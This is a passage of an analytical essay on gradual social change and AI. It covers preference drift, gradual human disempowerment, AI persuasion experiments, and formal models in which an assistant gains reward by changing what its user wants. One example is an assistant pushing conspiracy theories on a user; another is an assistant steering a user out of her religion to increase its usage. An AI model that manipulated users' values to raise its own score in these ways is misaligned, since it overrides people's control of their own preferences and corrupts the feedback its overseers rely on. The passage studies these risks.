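Unlike the self-torturer, Gandhi can have consistent preferences at every moment. The original Gandhi may rank five pills above both four and six, but his favorite stopping point keeps moving as he approaches it. He slides all the way down only if each version of him is willing to go about as far as the one before. If each round covered half as many points as the last, he would lose 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25, and never fall below 90%. If each round covered four fifths as many, he would end up at 75%. If each covered nineteen twentieths as many, he would approach zero. To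 predict how far a real society would slide, we would need to know whether, and how quickly, people become less willing to go further after each step.

At setting 1,000, the self-torturer wants his old life back, so a survey would at least reveal what had gone wrong. But Gandhi has no regrets after his last pill, and anyone who had only asked him whether he was satisfied with the latest pill would never have found a problem.

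Any reform that affects people's opinion of the next reform works a little like the pill. If parents can choose their children's eye color, choosing their temperament may seem less strange. Children whose parents chose their temperament might then see nothing wrong with choosing their own children's loyalties. Each generation could truthfully say that it had gone only slightly further than its parents. But moral progress can follow the same pattern. Giving the vote to some men without property made it easier to argue that everyone should have it, a result that would have appalled many people in 1750. So a result isn't necessarily bad just because people at the start would have rejected it.

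### When people can edit what they value

Biology has probably limited such slides so far. Culture changes people's values, but some wants are largely inherited and tend to pull fashions back. Some writers on AI argue that very capable systems would remove this limit even if they faithfully served humanity. These systems could help people use drugs, brain implants and genetic engineering to change what they want, and people could pass some of the changes on to their children. An AI that follows people's current values would help each generation change itself, and would then follow the new values. These writers compare such an AI to a self-driving car that steers wherever its own weather vane points. The car's movement turns the vane, so the direction of travel may have little to do with the wind.

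Under these conditions, values might settle down, swing back and forth, or become more and more extreme as people compete to be more devout than their neighbors. The writers worry most that values would drift aimlessly. Suppose a society becomes obsessed with blue cheese for no good reason. Today the fashion would pass, and people who find the cheese disgusting would still feel that way. If they had altered their genes to love it, their children would love it too. Similar genetic edits could change how much people care about strangers or how faithful they are to their partners. A majority might approve each edit after careful thought and still end up with almost none of the values people have now.

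In a simple model, whether small changes in values add up to a large one depends on whether something pulls the values back. If values take steps of equal length in random directions, after 10,000 steps they are typically about 100 step lengths from where they started. If something also pulls them back by 1% of their current distance from the start at each step, they typically stay about 7 step lengths away, however long the process lasts. Even a weak pull is enough, but it is unclear whether anything would still provide one when people can edit their biology. Without a pull, values are unlikely to return by luck. A random walk along a line is certain to return to its starting point eventually, but one on a three-dimensional grid returns only about a third of the time, and human values vary in far more than three ways.

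Averaging values over time wouldn't stop an AI from drifting with them. If values kept moving steadily in one direction, an AI that followed their average over the past century would move the same way at the same speed, about 50 years behind.

One objection is that a highly intelligent AI would foresee this result and, knowing that people are often unsure what they want, wouldn't simply do what each generation asked. This seems plausible, but the AI would need a reason to prefer an earlier generation's judgment to that of the people it now serves. If its designers give it one, they have locked in part of their own values. Otherwise, it may warn people about the next edit and then help them make it.

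Another objection is that new facts should change only what people want as a means to something else, not what they want for its own sake. Sensible people would therefore refuse to edit their basic values, the critics say, and an AI could safely fix those values in place. But people often can't say which of their wants are basic. Many already pay for drugs that reduce their hunger, and religious believers commonly try to change what they desire as well as how they behave. A defender of fixed values can reply that these people are serving some deeper goal, such as health or goodness, but then the AI would have to identify that goal correctly before fixing it in place.

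The changes might also stop. If people edited their values only to remove contradictions or to suit life in a technological society, they would eventually run out of reasons to continue. The blue cheese example assumes that they would also edit themselves for trivial reasons. People do follow trivial fashions, but they might be more careful with a change they can't easily reverse.

### Losing influence one convenience at a time

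Even if values stay fixed, people may lose the means to act on them. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen without any AI system deliberately seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to produce and pass on their ideas.

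Suppose AI systems come to do all of this work better and more cheaply than people. A firm that keeps its human managers loses business to one that replaces them. As wages shrink, a government gets more of its revenue from AI companies and less from its citizens, so it has less reason to keep the citizens satisfied. The government may resemble a state that lives on oil money and can ignore its taxpayers. Changes in one area then speed up changes in the others. Companies that earn most of the country's income can lobby for laws in their favor, and AI-written media can make those laws seem normal. People might accept each step because it saved money or gave them a better service. By the time they objected, voting and striking might have little effect.

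Some critics think people couldn't lose their influence this way if AI systems really did what their users wanted. Everyone would have an excellent adviser to warn them that they were losing influence and help them prevent it. People could also keep their influence through ownership. Pensioners don't work, yet they have money and votes, and governments listen closely to them.

These replies help, but I doubt good advice alone would be enough, since a manager can understand the danger and still use AI because competitors do. To stop the process, people would have to agree on rules that bind all competitors, probably including foreign ones, while they still had the power to enforce them. Pensioners' votes count in a system that other citizens help to maintain, and it's uncertain whether that system would last if it no longer depended on any citizens. But the argument doesn't establish how quickly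 people's influence would fall, or that governments would fail to notice a change that affected every worker in the country.

According to a more pessimistic argument, ordinary humans would probably die out or be forced to change beyond recognition within decades, even if AI developed smoothly, the first powerful systems were fairly kind, and good defences stopped any single system from taking over. Digital minds can copy and alter themselves quickly, and some will be greedier for resources than others. While there is plenty of unused matter and energy, kind systems can leave the Earth alone. By the time the unused supply runs out, the greedier systems will control most resources.

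Suppose, using invented figures, that greedy systems own 1% of all resources and grow by 15% a year, while generous systems own the rest and grow by 5%. After about 50 years, the greedy systems would own half of everything, even if no individual mind became less kind. Robin Hanson calls the present a "dream time", in which people can indulge ideals that don't help them survive or multiply, and he expects competition to end it.

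While the generous systems still had the advantage, they might agree to restrain the greedy ones. Strong defences might also protect the Earth indefinitely, even if humans lost the rest of the universe. And if the greedy minds were conscious and led good lives, their success might not be a disaster from every point of view. But Hanson argues that preventing such competition forever would require an authority with power over everyone, which could also prevent changes for the better. Some people therefore prefer to deal with nearer problems as they appear. Someone who saw an early steam engine in 1712 could hardly have planned for electricity and nuclear weapons, and might have done harm by trying.

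Slow change by itself doesn't protect people from either kind of competition. It might even help the competition continue, because people are less likely to object if each year's loss of influence is small enough to get used to. But it does give people more time to notice the trend and agree on limits, if they use it.

### Fixing a stopping point in advance

Alexander's solution to the Gandhi problem is a limit set in advance, which he calls a Schelling fence. A Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is an option that people can all settle on because it stands out from the others, as round numbers do. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he didn't trust his oath, he could give a friend the things he treasured most and ask the friend to destroy them if he took a sixth.

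Alexander explains how a fence works with the example of someone who wants to stop playing a computer game at midnight. When midnight comes, stopping at 12:10 always looks better than stopping now. But if midnight is the only limit the player is likely to respect, the real choice is between stopping now and probably playing all night.

The method has a theoretical gap. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) raises the objection that a broken plan can't be what makes the self-torturer irrational, because he would be just as foolish to reach setting 1,000 if he had never made a plan. White instead judges him by the plans he could reasonably have made at the start. In politics, citizens could similarly object that under any sensible plan the changes would have stopped by now, even if no law ever set a limit.

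Budolfson points out that nobody knows at the start where to set the limit. Trying a painful setting for a few minutes is very different from living with it for years, and the self-torturer also can't know how much he will enjoy money he has never had. Budolfson advises carrying on until you can tell that you have passed the best point, and then stopping. In the numerical example above, if the self-torturer notices once he has lost 25 of his 225 units, he stops at setting 400 with 200 units left, which is a small loss for not having to guess.

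The same advice would be disastrous for Gandhi, who would never think he had gone past the best point. It also works badly when harm appears late, as with a pollutant that causes cancer after twenty years. A society therefore has to decide whether it worries more about stopping too early, because it doesn't yet know what it will like, or about losing the judgment it needs to stop at all.

A country could let each generation choose its own working hours, but decide beforehand never to give up free elections or the ability to run its hospitals without AI. These limits would protect people's power to change their minds, though later voters may still want to change the limits. Quinn thought that a reasonable strategy remains binding if it correctly anticipated all the facts, including facts about preferences. By that standard, a new discovery could justify changing the limits, but a shift in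 preferences that the limits were meant to guard against could not.

Making one exception doesn't always lead to more. Alexander notes that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years, and people there seem comfortable with this exception to free speech. He suggests that an exception can become a new limit once tradition protects it.

### Comparing with earlier stages and with other communities

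People could also compare each new stage with where they started. This works in the voting example, since everyone would vote for A over D. It helps the self-torturer much less. By the values in the table, he is better off than at the start until he reaches setting 900, so he would lose his whole gain before the comparison gave him a reason to stop. He needs to compare each setting with the best one so far. People who compare this year only with last year will miss the decline for the same reason he does.

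In the Gandhi example, it matters who compares the original man with the later one. After fifty pills, Gandhi may find his original self absurdly squeamish. It would help if he had written down, before the first pill, what he would count as going too far. A country could likewise ask people which changes would make them want to stop, and publish their answers at every later vote. The answers shouldn't be able to block a change, because people in 1750 would have given some terrible ones. But later voters would at least have to explain why they disagree, and "we have learned that women can govern" is a better explanation than "nobody minds any more".

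Living people, unlike written records, can answer questions about things the writers never imagined, which is a reason to let some communities stay unchanged while the rest of the world moves on. The Amish, for example, already live without many common technologies. Such communities would show what the others had given up, and their members could judge each new stage by something close to the original values.

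This has serious flaws as an experiment, though. The people who stay in an unchanged community are the ones who like it, so their contentment is weak evidence of how others would feel there. They also see what happens outside and may change their values in response. If the changes include cures for diseases, it would be cruel to withhold them for the sake of a comparison, especially from children who never agreed to take part. And if the pessimists about competition are right, the communities would survive only as long as more powerful neighbors chose to protect them.

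### Chains of improvements that don't go in circles

Someone whose preferences form a loop can become what economists call a money pump. Andreou describes a man who would pay a dollar to swap computer C for B, another to swap B for A, and another to swap A for C. After making all three trades willingly, he has the computer he started with and three dollars less. If people's preferences change as their lives change, a whole society might go in a similar circle, approving one reform after another until it was back where it started. It would then be hard to call any of the reforms an improvement.

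Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, gives conditions under which accepted small steps can't lead to an unwanted result. He considers preferences that depend on past consumption. In an improvement sequence, people move to a situation they prefer at the time, their preferences adjust to it, and they may then move again. He calls preferences adaptive if, roughly speaking, being in a situation makes people value it more relative to the alternatives. If people with adaptive preferences work 40 hours a week and prefer 35, they will still prefer 35 to 40 once they are used to the shorter week.

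That rules out going back and forth between two situations, but on its own it doesn't rule out longer cycles. Take three situations, X, Y and Z. From best to worst, people in X rank them Y, X, Z, people in Y rank them Z, Y, X, and people in Z rank them X, Z, Y. Everyone who moves is glad to have moved, yet they go from X to Y to Z and back to X forever.

Von Weizsäcker's theorem therefore needs more conditions. *Continuity* means that preferences don't jump when the options change very slightly. *Non-satiation* means that having more of something can always make people better off. He also requires a technical condition he calls *regularity*. If adaptive preferences meet these conditions, improvement sequences never go in circles. The published version, *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), also states the reverse, that preferences must be adaptive if improvement sequences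 never go in circles.

He also proves that when there are no circles, we can give every situation x a number V(x) that doesn't depend on what people currently prefer. If V(y) is greater than V(x), people can get from x to y by a series of changes, each of which they prefer at the time. This result is valuable for anyone who wants to judge policies by people's own wishes. It means a society that changes gradually could have a consistent direction even though its preferences keep adapting.

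The result doesn't apply to the self-torturer, because von Weizsäcker starts from the standard economic model, in which a person's preferences at any one time contain no loops. It also doesn't rule out cycles in majority voting. In the voting example, everyone's preferences are fixed and consistent, yet a vote between D and A would take the country back to where it started.

A consistent direction also does not have to be a good one. At each stage Gandhi prefers to take more pills, and afterwards he is glad that he did, so he never goes in a circle. We could number each stage by how many pills he has taken. The number would always rise, and it would reach 100 when he was most murderous. A function of this kind can therefore rank situations by where people's changing preferences lead without measuring how good those situations are. If V did apply to a real society, it would also mean that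 people could be led by steps they approved to any situation with a higher number, including one they would have refused outright at the start.

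## AI systems that serve preferences they also influence

In a transition run by AI, the same system might propose each step, explain it to the people who approve it, and record what they think of it afterwards. Slow change would then produce a long record of their opinions, but this is good evidence of what people want only if the system hasn't shaped those opinions.

Suppose the working week is 40 hours and people want 30. A country judges an AI system by how close the actual week is to the week people want. Each year the system can either shorten the week by an hour or talk people into wanting one hour more. Either way, the gap shrinks by an hour a year and closes after ten years. People end up working 30 hours in the first case and 40 in the second, but the yearly satisfaction figures are identical. Slower change makes this problem worse in one respect, because the system has more conversations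 with people between votes.

### How strongly AI can shift opinions

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how far a single conversation can change someone's view of a policy. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated it again. The conversations typically took 14 minutes. Compared with people who had chatted about something non-political, those who talked to AI moved about 14 points towards the proposal. Members of the public moved their partners by 4.7 points, and elite debaters, who had helped choose the topics and had done about eight hours of paid research, moved theirs by 8.3. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking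 to the various human groups.

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were very bad at noticing inaccuracies. People may therefore feel equally well informed whether the claims they heard were true or false.

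Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment, AI persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did. But after about four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

This favors waiting. If a vote is held ten months after a persuasive conversation, roughly 85% of the effect may have worn off. But waiting helps only if the conversations stop, and people may talk to a personal assistant every day. The experiments don't show what years of daily conversation would do. They were also about policy opinions, which may be easier to change than how much someone values their work.

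### A model in which the user can change

Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI systems to persuade. A system can also learn to influence people without being told to, because influencing them improves its score. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem mathematically.

They start from the *Markov decision process*, the standard model of a system that makes a series of decisions. The model consists of the possible states of the world, the possible actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total score over the *horizon*, the number of steps that count.

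In the standard model, the reward function represents what the user wants and never changes. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each mental state the user might be in. The mental state, written θ, includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Each action affects both the next state of the world and the next θ. They call this model a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*.

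With this change, there may no longer be a single best policy. The same user can score the same step high on Monday and low on Friday, and somebody has to decide which score counts, even if θ is treated as one more fact about the world.

In one of their examples, a system can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first one at −100. However, it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores every later one at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, a system that shows him theories at all of H steps collects

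−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

This is negative for one step, zero for two, and positive for any longer horizon. Nobody told the system to change Bob. It gains by changing him because the later Bob gives higher scores. Over ten steps, the totals depend on which Bob does the scoring:

| Whose scores count | Always show theories | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | 800 | 0 |
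| Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 | 0 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | 0 |

Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time are close to the first row. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers is closer to the second, as is a government's practice of asking people after each reform whether they are now content.

If the system uses Bob's original scores, it can't gain by changing them. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system starts, it will keep him that way even if he begins to have doubts. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant encourages him until he becomes one, and he then hates it. By the standard of his original ambition, the assistant should keep him writing poetry forever.

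Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give such a system:

| Objective | Rule | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user scores each step as it happens | Can reward making the user easier to please |
| Final reward | The user scores every step at the end | Rewards influence even more, since earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | The original user scores every step | Can lock in old preferences or make the later user miserable |
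| Natural-shifts reward | The user scores each step as the person they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people do better than that, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the system may not alter how the user's preferences develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Only the next step counts | Limits what the system can do and still rewards quick tricks |
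| Privileged reward | One chosen reward function scores every step | Somebody has to choose it, and it can still reward influence |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the user must find the policy at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

The myopic objective applies the idea of small steps to the system's own planning. It protects Bob, because the next step brings a loss of 100 and the system considers nothing beyond it. But it fails with clickbait, which gets a click now and reduces trust later. A system that plans only one step ahead picks clickbait every time, while one that plans further ahead can learn to avoid it.

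Longer horizons bring back the incentive to change the user. Carroll and colleagues prove this for real-time reward in a simple class of cases, where the user can change only once and can't change back. If the changed user would give higher average scores in the long run than the unchanged user ever could, changing the user is the best policy once the horizon is long enough. Suppose a system persuades people to like long hours. Their annoyance lowers its score by 100 points in the first year, but their new preference raises it by 10 points in each later year. The system loses 10 points over ten years but gains 390 over fifty. A system that plans a slow transition as a whole therefore has more to gain from changing people than one that plans a quick transition.

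ParetoUD resembles the cautious rule that people must want a change both before and after living with it, except that every possible version of the user gets a veto. From the policies that no version vetoes, the designer picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. In Bob's case, the original Bob vetoes the theories, so the system does nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that this will happen often, and suggest that it may be a reason to question whether the system should be built.

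They also point out that we can't tell from the scores which changes are bad. If the example used piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, and Bob hated the first lesson but loved every later one, the scores would be the same. Many people would approve of the lessons and not of the theories, but any rule based only on the scores has to treat them alike.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think ParetoUD would recommend inaction too often to be useful. They argue that AI systems will influence their users whatever designers do, so designers should decide which influence to allow. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It treats preferences as having several layers, from momentary wants to lasting values, and distinguishes what a system does from how it presents options to people.

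In this model, the system tries to improve the user's well-being within five limits. It shouldn't set people's momentary wants against their deeper values. People should still endorse the whole course of events at the end. The system's influence on preferences should stay within bounds, and on average it shouldn't increase factual errors that affect what people want. When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

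The limit on influence is the closest to a rule about step size. Let D(t) be the distance at step t between the preferences a person can be expected to have with the system and those they would have under some baseline. The baseline might be no intervention or, for a teaching system, a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran require that

D(t) < δ at every step, and D(0) + D(1) + … + D(T) ≤ B

They describe δ as the largest shift allowed in a single step. But D(t) measures the distance from the baseline, not from the previous step, so the formula limits how far preferences can be from the baseline at any time. Suppose δ is 2 hours and the baseline preference is a 30-hour week. An assistant that raises someone's preference to 31 hours overnight stays within the limit, while one that raises it by six minutes a month exceeds the limit after 20 months. For a slow transition, this is arguably better than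 a limit on speed, which would let any number of small shifts add up.

A permanent shift of one hour adds 1 to the sum at every step, so it reaches a limit of 20 in 20 steps even if the assistant does nothing more. In a long enough transition, any lasting change would break the limit on the sum, including changes that people are glad of. Requiring people to endorse the outcome is also not enough on its own, because Gandhi would endorse it after his last pill. The other limits have to stop him before then.

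*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) studies nearly the opposite danger, that personal assistants might hold people back. At each step of its model, a user's values move a fraction w of the way towards the values that suit present conditions. They also move a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's picture of the user, because the assistant keeps treating the user as the person it has learned about. That picture moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values. The model also includes random exploration and the influence of friends, but we can see the main result without them.

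Suppose conditions change at a constant speed v. Without an assistant, the user's lag would level off at v/w, as in the earlier model of competition and working hours. The assistant's picture trails the user by v/λ for the same reason, so it pulls the user back by αv/λ per step. The user has to overcome this pull as well, and the lag grows to

(v/w)(1 + α/λ)

With the standard values in the paper (α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the assistant doubles the lag. If each step is a year and the most suitable working week gets 12 minutes shorter every year, people prefer a week that is 4 hours too long without assistants and 8 hours too long with them.

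In simulations, Tomašev and colleagues found that a strong pull from the assistant also slowed recovery from sudden changes in conditions, especially when the assistant was slow to update. Users in the model rely on an assistant as long as it agrees with them, so both can fall behind without the user having any reason to stop relying on it. In another version of the model, conditions partly follow people's values because institutions respond to what people want. If institutions respond as quickly as people learn, society moves at half the speed of the outside changes that drive it. Adding assistants with the model's standard settings lowers that fraction from a half to a third.

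Tomašev and colleagues suggest that assistants should influence users less and update faster when users' values have fallen behind current conditions. That requires someone to know which values suit those conditions. The model assumes that conditions always improve. The researchers acknowledge that if, for example, respect for human rights were declining, an assistant that holds people to their old values could be protective. These results come from the equations they chose, not from measurements of real users.

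If something like this happens, it creates a problem for the averaging argument. In a version with only the user and the assistant, and with α equal to λ, someone whose preference shifts by 4 hours after a new experience drifts back until the shift is only 2 hours. Their answers become steadier over the years, but partly because of the assistant.

### Legitimate and illegitimate changes of values

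An assistant can go wrong by causing changes in a person's values that it shouldn't, or by preventing changes that it should allow. Ammann, who argued that human values are malleable, separates legitimate from illegitimate changes by how far the person determines the process. People often change their values by reflecting, learning new facts or trying new things. An outside influence can leave them in charge of that process, or it can take control by selecting what they see and biasing how they think about it. On this account, Bob's piano lessons are a legitimate influence if he signed up for them and can stop, but the conspiracy theories aren't, because he never agreed to anything that would change him in that way.

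A harder case is that of a woman who grew up in a strict religious community and starts using an AI assistant. Over a year she asks it hundreds of questions, gets true answers, loses her faith and leaves. Her earlier self would have been horrified, but she asked every question herself and could have stopped at any time, so the change seems legitimate.

Now suppose that people who leave such communities use the assistant more, and that its training rewarded heavy use, so it has learned to choose the true answers most likely to make her leave. The conversation might be the same word for word. The change now seems less legitimate, because this assistant would have steered her out even if she had been looking for reasons to stay, whereas the first would have helped her find them. Neither a transcript nor her later approval can show the difference. Somebody would have to examine how the system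 chooses its answers, for instance by testing it with simulated users who want opposite things.

The community had also shaped her values, and may have kept arguments from her. If it had banned the assistant, she might have stayed and been content, but she would hardly have determined her own values. By Ammann's criterion, the second assistant fairly clearly left her less in charge than the first did. I don't think the criterion settles whether the second assistant was worse for her than having none, because everyone starts with values they got from someone else.

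### Calculating what people would want

If AI systems influence people while they wait, it might seem better to calculate now what people would eventually want. Yudkowsky made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *decision* is box A, but his *volition*, what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should work out humanity's volition, which is roughly what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where the resulting wishes agree.

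He uses three terms for the difficulties with such a calculation. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. If chance events would decide whether someone ends up wanting 28 hours of work or 38, their volition has a lot of spread. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when a person would want a short week if they had a long one and a long week if they had a short one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would agree at once if someone told him where the diamond was, so the distance is short. It would be medium if he needed years of education first, and long if he couldn't understand the result at all.

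The AI needs more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. Spread, muddle and distance all weaken a wish to do something faster than they weaken a warning against it. Intensity also matters, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a mild, muddled one shared by 60%. Where humanity's course depends on decisions it hasn't made yet, the AI should leave the options open and wait. If the calculation becomes too chaotic, it should stop rather than guess. For working hours, such an AI might prevent anyone from permanently abolishing work, because so many people would come to regret it, without choosing a number of hours itself. Calculation therefore replaces waiting only on questions where people's eventual answer is easy to predict.

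Carroll and colleagues classify the proposal as a privileged reward, because somebody has to decide which idealised version of people counts. Yudkowsky tries to reduce this problem by including only the desires that people would want included. But a programmer still has to write the first version of the procedure that identifies those desires.

### Whether prediction can replace experience

Even an imperfect prediction could save time. If a single answer about working hours is typically off by 5 hours because of mood, and a prediction is typically off by 2.5, the prediction is about as accurate as the average of four independent answers. Where public moods last ten years, those four answers could take decades to collect. However, we could find out how accurate the predictions are only by letting some people live with the change and seeing what they then want, because a system that correctly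 predicts how people will feel about a new bus route may still be wrong about a world without work.

Predictions also affect the people they are about. People who hear that they will be happiest with 31 hours may move towards 31, as traders in the repeated markets moved towards uninformative prices. Researchers could reduce this problem by keeping the prediction sealed until people have tried a shorter week. This would test the system's accuracy, but people would still have to try the shorter week themselves.

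Transformative experiences, such as having a first child, are harder to predict. The system might need to simulate a person in so much detail that the simulated person lives through the experience. In that case, somebody would still suffer the bad outcomes the calculation was meant to avoid.

The question of legitimacy comes up again inside the calculation, because imaginary people who grow up together will persuade and manipulate each other, as real people do. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI could leave out social influences that people would judge not worth extrapolating, such as the most addictive television. That is sensible, but it requires the same distinction between good and bad influence that made the religious woman's case difficult. People who think they should steer their own lives may also object to an AI deciding matters for them, even on the basis of a perfect prediction.

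### Separating deliberation from competition

Paul Christiano suggests protecting the time people spend working out what they want. A country that spent ten years thinking about its future might lose to one that spent them growing richer and better armed, and an agreement to stop competing during that time would be very hard to arrange. Christiano would instead have AI systems compete for their owners, earning money, defending them and gathering influence while the owners deliberate in safety. The owners would later tell the systems how to use what they had gained. He imagined deliberation lasting ten years or more, perhaps a generation, though he wasn't sure there would be that much time.

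The plan depends on AI systems that faithfully serve their owners, but persuasion makes it hard to separate deliberation from competition, because people do both by talking to each other. An AI system that shields its owner from manipulation has to decide which arguments get through, so it influences the owner too. Christiano expects this to be messy and doesn't claim to have a clean solution.

Wei Dai, another writer on AI and philosophy, objects that competition may be what has kept human deliberation from going badly wrong. Societies that reasoned poorly either copied more successful ones or lost to them. People also use beliefs to show others who they are, so without outside pressure their standards of reasoning might drift as fashions do. Dai thinks humanity could easily lose more than half of its future's potential value to bad deliberation. For example, people might come to believe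 something false and tell their AI systems to lock it in. Christiano guessed the loss at about 10% from failures that the wisest people alive could avoid and another 10% from harder ones. He sees little evidence that societies decline permanently in this way, and thinks competition was never a reliable safeguard.

These numbers are guesses, and there is little historical evidence to check them against, because no large society has been secure and free from competition for long. If Dai is right, a long quiet period could leave people with worse judgment than they had at the start, and their later answers would deserve less weight.

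Christiano is particularly worried that people will be able to make a bad conclusion permanent, and he is inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI could make possible. Such restrictions seem helpful whichever of them is right, since people who come to believe something false could still change their minds. But they could prevent useful commitments. Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to ignore that instruction. If she can't bind herself, the assistant will always follow her later request. In the same way, Gandhi would get a sixth pill if he asked for one.

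## Time to correct mistakes and time to adjust

People who can still change their minds also need a way to undo what they have already done, as premise 5 requires. This makes slow change useful even if everyone wants the same thing and always will, because they may not know whether a particular reform will bring it about. Small steps can reveal a mistake while it is still easy to reverse.

### The value of turning back early

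Dewatripont and Roland (1995) analysed this problem for countries leaving communism. In *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, they model a government that chooses the speed and order of reforms whose results nobody can predict.

A hypothetical reform with two parts illustrates the main idea. The reform is equally likely to work or fail, and the country gains 10 if it works and loses 8 if it fails. Undoing the whole reform leaves the country 6 worse off than if it had never started, but undoing only the first part leaves it 2 worse off. Introducing the parts one at a time reduces the gain by 1 if the country completes the reform, because people wait longer for the benefits.

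| Plan | If the reform works | If it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Two steps, and the first reveals the outcome | 9 | −2 | 3.5 |
| Two steps, and the first reveals nothing | 9 | −7 | 1 |

When the first step reveals whether the reform will work, turning back early saves 4 in the half of cases where it fails, or 2 on average. Economists call this the *option value* of going gradually. The delay lowers the payoff by 1 in the half of cases where the reform works, or 0.5 on average, so the gradual plan is better by 1.5.

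The informative gradual plan is better than the sudden one only if undoing the reform early means a smaller loss than undoing it late. If undoing the first part meant a loss of 6, the same as undoing the whole reform, the gradual plan would be worth only 1.5 and the sudden plan would be better. The two plans are equally good when the loss from undoing the first part is 5.

Most first steps reveal something between everything and nothing. Suppose the first part gives the right impression with probability p, and the country continues if it looks good and turns back if it looks bad. The gradual plan is then worth

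8p − 4.5

This is more than 2 only if the impression is right at least 81% of the time. A vague first impression that is right less than 69% of the time is worth nothing, because the country would do better to ignore it and finish the reform.

Dewatripont and Roland conclude that gradual reform may also be easier to start. If the reform in the example had only a 30% chance of working, people would reject the sudden version because it would be worth −1.2. The gradual version, with an informative first step, would be worth 1.3.

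The option value comes from uncertainty about the reform as a whole. Sometimes people know how many will gain and lose, but not which group they will be in. If 60% will gain 1 and 40% will lose 2, everyone expects to lose 0.2 and votes against the reform, although a majority would want to keep it afterwards. Grigoriadis's university lecture slides, *Transition*, present a version of the model for this case in which gradual reform is never better than sudden reform. A first step can show people which group they are in, but the reform's overall effect was already known.

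The order of the steps matters too. Roland (2001), in *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics*, recommends starting with the reforms most likely to please voters, who will then accept less popular ones to keep what they have gained. For example, a government could give everyone Fridays off at full pay and raise taxes to pay for it two years later. Voters who would have rejected the whole package might then accept the tax. They may have learned that free Fridays are worth the tax, as gradual change is supposed to let them do, or they may just have got used to having Fridays off. A government that chose the order to win the second vote has little reason to find out which.

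### When a first step is informative

China's return to household farming around 1980 was close to an ideal first step, because a harvest could show within a year whether families grew more on their own than in a collective, and villages that hadn't yet switched provided a comparison.

A first step can mislead people when the parts of a reform depend on each other. If a government frees prices before there is any competition, monopolies may charge more. People could conclude that free prices are a mistake, even though they would work well once new firms had opened. In the numerical example, a country whose first step always looks bad turns back every time, so it loses 2 on every attempt and never gains the 10.

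The opposite mistake is at least as worrying with AI. A hospital might let an AI system suggest treatments while experienced doctors check them, and see excellent results for years. Those results are weak evidence about what will happen once the doctors have retired and nobody can check the suggestions.

Small steps also reveal little about rare disasters. If each of 20 steps has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, the total risk is about 18%, but most societies would complete all 20 without trouble and become more confident each time. Making the steps smaller reduces the total risk only if it makes each one safer.

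Time is most useful for correcting mistakes when people can already see the problem they have to solve. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use this to argue for a slow AI takeoff, in which AI takes years or decades to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Researchers trying to make such systems safe today don't know what form the systems will take, so some of their work may prove useless. In a slow takeoff, they would have a period of knowing much better what they were dealing with, which might make their work several times more valuable. Many more people would also see the danger as imminent, so the total amount of safety work might grow by a factor of hundreds.

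Cotton-Barratt and Ord nevertheless think researchers should mostly prepare for a fast takeoff, because so little other work would get done in that case. Their estimates are guesses based on the assumption that people will respond to visible danger. If AI becomes a little more capable every year and nothing terrible happens, people may instead dismiss the warnings. They may also come to depend on AI so heavily that they won't consider giving it up, and turning back would then get harder with every step. Some AI developers also use the correction argument to defend releasing their systems early.

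### Polanyi and Toffler on the speed of change

A reform that everyone wants and that works as planned can still hurt people who have no time to adjust. Adjusting here means finding new work, learning new skills or setting up new institutions. It differs from adaptation, in which people's preferences change.

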